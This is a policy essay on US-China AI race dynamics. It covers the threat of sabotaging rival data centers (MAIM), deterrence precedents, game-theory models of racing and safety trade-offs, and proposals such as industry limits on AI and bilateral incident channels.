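Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. The first step is spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, and then open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems. Missile strikes on data centers come next, and then wider war. They think a determined attacker would get through. A large underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

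Mazarr objects that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both claims may be true, because ruining one training run is much easier than destroying a country's ability to start another. Unlike a uranium plant, a trained model can also be copied and kept in several places. An attack would therefore be more likely to delay a rival than to stop it.

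Whether an attack to delay a rival is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker expects to lose by it. Suppose a government rates its loss from a rival's dominance at 100 and thinks an attack has an even chance of preventing that dominance. If the attack is a bombing raid with an expected loss of 40, mainly because it might start a nuclear war, it makes sense only when the government thinks the rival is more than 80 percent likely to become dominant otherwise. If the attack is malware that looks like a hardware fault, with an expected loss of 2, that probability only has to exceed 4 percent. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds shows why covert sabotage is a much more realistic danger than bombing.

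Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting a first strike. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might fail. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. On the other hand, Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

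The first of these reasons for restraint is weakening. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But in the Cuban precedent, Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike. Hendrycks and colleagues offer two other precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack happened, even though neither country had the bomb yet. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a covert attack that did happen, in which the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment program.

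China may also have less reason to attack than the argument assumes. It could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, copy them and try to put them to better use. Mueller points out that this strategy would make spying the priority and an attack on American AI counterproductive. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they think it might start if it came to believe a race was under way.

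In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, states that were behind often started conflicts late in play. Teams play governments and AI companies, and a facilitator decides the results of their moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) bases this finding on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. The pattern fits the logic of preventive attack, but it is weak evidence about real governments. The games were not a controlled experiment, the rules assume that AI will transform the world, and players do not suffer the consequences of the wars they start. Players may also take more risks when they know the game is nearly over.

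### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of attack to deter states from seeking AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that expects rivals to wreck its bid for dominance has less reason to make one. They believe this deterrent already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage, but they think governments need to keep it stable. They want rivals to make clear how they would respond to specific actions, build data centers far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

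They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers. They base this proposal on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to retaliation.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, think MAIM would make war more likely. As Mazarr recounts their objections, there is no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia," and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then stop them from striking, which would reward speed and secrecy.

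The three also question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if it continued and its rivals sabotaged the project.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Rivals would fear and misread each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Warnings and inspections that both sides agreed to would at least reduce the confusion. They do not think a threat needs an exact threshold, since American generals have not made clear which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threat. A country determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. They hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can verify one another's conduct.

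The point about the race is fair, but preparing for sabotage can still add to the danger. Agencies would have to break into foreign systems long before any crisis, and a government that discovered them could not easily tell whether they were taking a precaution or starting an attack.

The reply also relies on covert sabotage for two incompatible purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, but they also say that early attacks can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival can't learn that from an attack disguised as a fault. Large training runs are also unpredictable enough to produce many real faults, and governments that expect sabotage may mistake these for attacks, much as a seagull on a radar screen might be mistaken for one in Schelling's example.

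### Weapons or hostages?

MAIM borrows its name from mutual assured destruction, but Mazarr says it "inverts the true logic" of that arrangement. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's means of retaliation, whereas MAIM works only if each side can destroy the other's AI project. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling described a new kind of arms control that aimed to improve the ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran, unlike China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

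It is harder to say whether MAIM depends on the kind of vulnerability Schelling wanted to remove. He wanted weapons to be safe from attack but accepted that cities would not be, and the 1972 treaty followed much the same logic. A data center used to develop superintelligence is not much like a weapon or a city. Destroying it would not disarm its owner, who could still retaliate with missiles and hackers, so neither side could save its own project simply by sabotaging the other's first. In this respect MAIM is more stable than a standoff between two air forces parked on open runways, where either side could disarm the other by striking first.

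Deterrence by sabotage is also less stable than nuclear deterrence because a country with secure missiles can wait, while one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes. Schelling's rule "When in doubt, wait" would then be bad advice. The threat of retaliation in kind would also do little to restrain the side that was behind, which might be glad to lose its own project if the leader lost a better one. Mueller and his colleagues compare this to trading a rook for a queen. And if armies came to depend on the same data centers to defend themselves, those centers would become the kind of exposed weapons Schelling feared.

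Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. It would disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed.

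This is closer to Schelling's advice because it makes waiting safer, and it suits a world in which AI advances gradually. It is less convincing if one country could still gain a sudden and decisive lead. Hiding and hardening data centers would then protect the project the rival feared, and the rival might see it as the last step before a bid for dominance, a reaction Hendrycks and Khoja warn of. A promise not to attack would do little to reassure the rival at that point, as Mazarr partly recognizes when he says that promises alone cannot overcome the lack of trust.

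Schelling's discussion of disarmament suggests that it would be hard to enforce limits by threat. He imagined an international force whose job was to stop countries from rearming, and he thought its "knottiest strategic problem" would be a major power that rearmed anyway. A threat to use nuclear weapons then would not be credible. But he thought containment might work against a country vulnerable to blockade. AI developers are similarly vulnerable because they depend on a few chip suppliers, though the most important suppliers are in Taiwan.

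### Military AI and the time to decide

The race could also make a first strike more likely by speeding up war. Schelling wrote that if weapons could do decisive damage almost without warning, the outcome of a crisis would depend on "who first finds the suspense unbearable." Rendall and colleagues warn that military AI will leave leaders less time in a crisis and may tempt some of them to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of that decision. But the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, the "dead hand," to order retaliation if its leaders were killed, and weaker nuclear states might want something similar.

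Brundage describes a related danger that he calls a flash war, after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on two sides would respond to each other so quickly that the fighting would spread before anyone understood what was happening.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that states confident of their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with it. If so, governments with secure forces have good reason to keep AI out of launch decisions. A government that doubted its forces would survive a first strike would be most tempted to use AI in those decisions, and a rival's rapid progress in AI could cause that doubt.

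## How do AI companies and governments speed each other up, and what could slow them?

Alarm can also make a rival work faster instead of attacking. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto competing products. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also declared a code red and postponed other products to improve ChatGPT. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has also pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reports that he called this necessary to win the race to AGI.

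These episodes are evidence of haste but not of carelessness. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a clause that connects the two. The company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it must first confirm that the risk has really changed and announce the adjustment. This makes some sense, because strict safeguards on one model protect people less once an equally dangerous model is available without them. But if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

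An AI company that falls behind is in much less danger than an air force whose bombers are parked on open runways. A rival's new model does not destroy the company's computers or scatter its staff, and the company can often release a better model a few months later. It loses little by taking a week to study the rival's model, so the premium on haste that worried Schelling is mostly absent.

The pressure is slower, but companies still fear coming second because the first to build AGI might gain an advantage that nobody else could overcome. Some of their moves are hard to reverse. They commit money to data centers years in advance, and they cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

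Precautions can also look like bids for dominance. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, advised the United States to build a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could use some of that lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use it that way. Even if it did, China would find the lead easier to see than the safety purpose behind it.

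Companies and governments give each other reasons to hurry. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals," and the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground when it argues against regulating AI. The political scientist Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Executives strengthen the case for public support and lighter rules when they warn about China, and officials who talk about winning encourage both the companies and Beijing to expect a race.

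### Would either side stop if the other did?

Reassurance can slow a race only in an assurance game, where each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race ahead even if it were sure the other would hold back, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties that make cheating not worth it.

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. A related essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to the stag hunt. The stag, the reward for cooperating, is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as overestimating the other country's threat and escalating in response.

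Abraham and colleagues at RAND are less hopeful. They expect incentives to favor acceleration until governments share an understanding of the risks and build ways to coordinate. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gains *A*, and the other gains a smaller amount, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

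Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the loss and an assurance game if it is smaller. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and a country that holds back alone has a one-in-four chance of coming first. The expected results for one country are then as follows.

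| | Small shared risk (*c* = 10) | Large shared risk (*c* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It holds back alone | 30 | 10 |

With the small risk, a country does better by accelerating whether or not its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. With the large risk, a country would hold back if it trusted its rival enough to put the chance that the rival will accelerate below one in three.

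The two countries also have to agree about the danger, as Abraham and colleagues assume they do. If Washington put the risk at 30 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would accelerate regardless, and Washington, expecting this, would accelerate too. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore most reliable if both governments take the risk of catastrophe seriously and each knows that the other does.

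The model is too gloomy in one respect. In the model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Joining a rival that is already racing therefore adds no risk, and even a near-certain catastrophe would give a country no reason to hold back alone. In reality, two reckless projects are surely more dangerous than one, and a country that stayed careful would at least avoid causing a disaster itself.

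Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them reaches AGI, so each can punish cheating by accelerating in every later round. This threat can sustain restraint if both countries earn more from ordinary AI in the meantime by cooperating, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. The threat weakens as AGI seems closer, because there may not be time to carry it out. An agreement would be easier to keep if the countries made it well before either thought it was about to win.

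### Should rivals know how close they are?

How much safety a team gives up may also depend on what it knows about its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

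A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *e* is 1 and two teams know each other's capability. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops every precaution. The leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

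Secrecy changes this. A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to be ahead and stays careful. A weak one cuts corners, but it usually wins only if its rival is weak too. When capability matters a lot, two weak teams are a rarer combination than two teams of similar strength, so secrecy is safer. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
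|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce rivalry, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Milder rivalry, capability matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues note the exception in the second row, that openness can be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a great deal. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the situation in the first column, because nobody knew which approach would work. That column no longer describes companies that can forecast what a larger training run will achieve.

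The main result depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so a better score only raises the chance of winning, at a rate they call decisiveness. If two teams are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and more than 99 percent when it is 50.

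In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, openness reduces the risk, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and teams that are close together have less to gain by cutting corners. The two papers therefore disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth.

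A second change to the model makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but a losing team can also cause an accident during its tests. When Emery-Xu and colleagues counted the loser's precautions too, each team relied partly on the other's caution and took less care itself.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program but kept the real figures secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviets had 4. Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it also made the Americans hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to show how the model works, so the cases don't test it. They do show that both ignorance and knowledge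 of a rival's progress can speed up a race.

AI companies know a good deal about one another because they can test each other's released models, though not the unreleased ones. A small lead in ordinary products is seldom decisive, since customers can switch and competitors can catch up. The assumptions that make a race more dangerous describe AI development better if developers believe that the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently. They might then cut corners even if that belief is wrong.

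### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Much of the American case for speed depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that a race has begun. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, such as by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That would be odd if it thought everything depended on staying ahead.

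The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Some of the people who tell the story probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and benefit from policies that favor speed.

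The evidence that China isn't racing is stronger for superintelligence than for AI in general. China's five-year plan leaves little doubt that it wants to lead in advanced technology, but it can pursue that aim through robots, factories and cheap models without betting on a sudden leap to superintelligence. China could also have a secret superintelligence program despite the lack of public signs, and its leaders could change their minds.

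China might race to build AI because the United States believes it is already racing. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (September 2026) describes how each country sees the other as the obstacle to a global approach. If Washington speeds up because it believes Beijing is racing, Beijing will have more reason to race, and its response will seem to prove Washington right. In the late 1950s, the United States made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles, and it had built more than 1,000 of its own by 1965.

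### Could companies agree on a limit?

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the leading developers slow down together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on AI models, with a common measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman set out the broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*.

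Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

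A limit needs a number that competitors can compare. One possibility is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, and a lower score is better. But predicting text is only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous. A company could also make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, without improving their text predictions much. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore shift competition towards reinforcement learning without slowing the race.

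If small leads are decisive, publishing scores could prompt companies that learn they are nearly level to cut corners on safety, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Once a limit was in force, the same scores would help each company check that the others were keeping to it. It would therefore be safer to agree on the limit before making detailed comparisons routine, though companies would struggle to choose a sensible limit without comparing some scores first.

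An agreement among American companies would also leave out Chinese ones. A common objection to any slowdown is that authoritarian countries would keep going. This objection is weaker if China is not racing to superintelligence, but an American pause could still give Chinese companies time to catch up.

### What can talks between Washington and Beijing do?

The American and Chinese governments have begun with more modest steps. Before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. After the visit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and talks on the risks and benefits of AI. In its own account, the Chinese government said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and that "AI must be kept under human control."

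Lonergan treats these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary actions, such as setting up a hotline or giving advance notice, that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret. They are meant to reduce the risk that an accident or a misunderstanding will escalate. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's research or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

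Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake. If the two governments had a working communication channel, Washington could quickly explain what had happened and help stop the agent, and Beijing would have a reason to investigate before retaliating. But a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same explanation. The explanation would help most if Beijing could verify part of it, or could safely wait while it tried to.

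The channel can do less about the pace of development. It might help indirectly if the talks convinced each government that the other also feared losing control of AI, since that belief could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But if either government still thought winning was worth the risk, better communication would not stop it from racing.

The talks have continued. *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, a November 2 opinion article in Yicai Global, reported that the two governments had recently held a dialogue on AI and made their talks a formal mechanism. This fits the American account of the September meeting, which promised another exchange by November. In 2024 the two countries also made a narrower agreement, which Lonergan mentions, that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

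Proposals for going further differ on whether trust has to come first. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, writes that rebuilding basic trust is the only workable path, and that the U.S. and China should stop treating AI as a struggle for survival. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they agree instead on shared warning signs and on brakes that can be enforced without trust. Xiao's approach could be enough in an assurance game, while Wagman's would also work in a prisoner's dilemma if each country could detect cheating and punish it enough to deter it.

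The terms of a deal matter as well as its enforcement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must back its offer with a threat. China would see an agreement to freeze both countries at their current positions as defeat, even though the United States would see it as restraint. A threat might persuade China to negotiate, but unless the offer included a believable way for China to catch up, the threat could also convince Beijing that the United States wanted to keep it behind.
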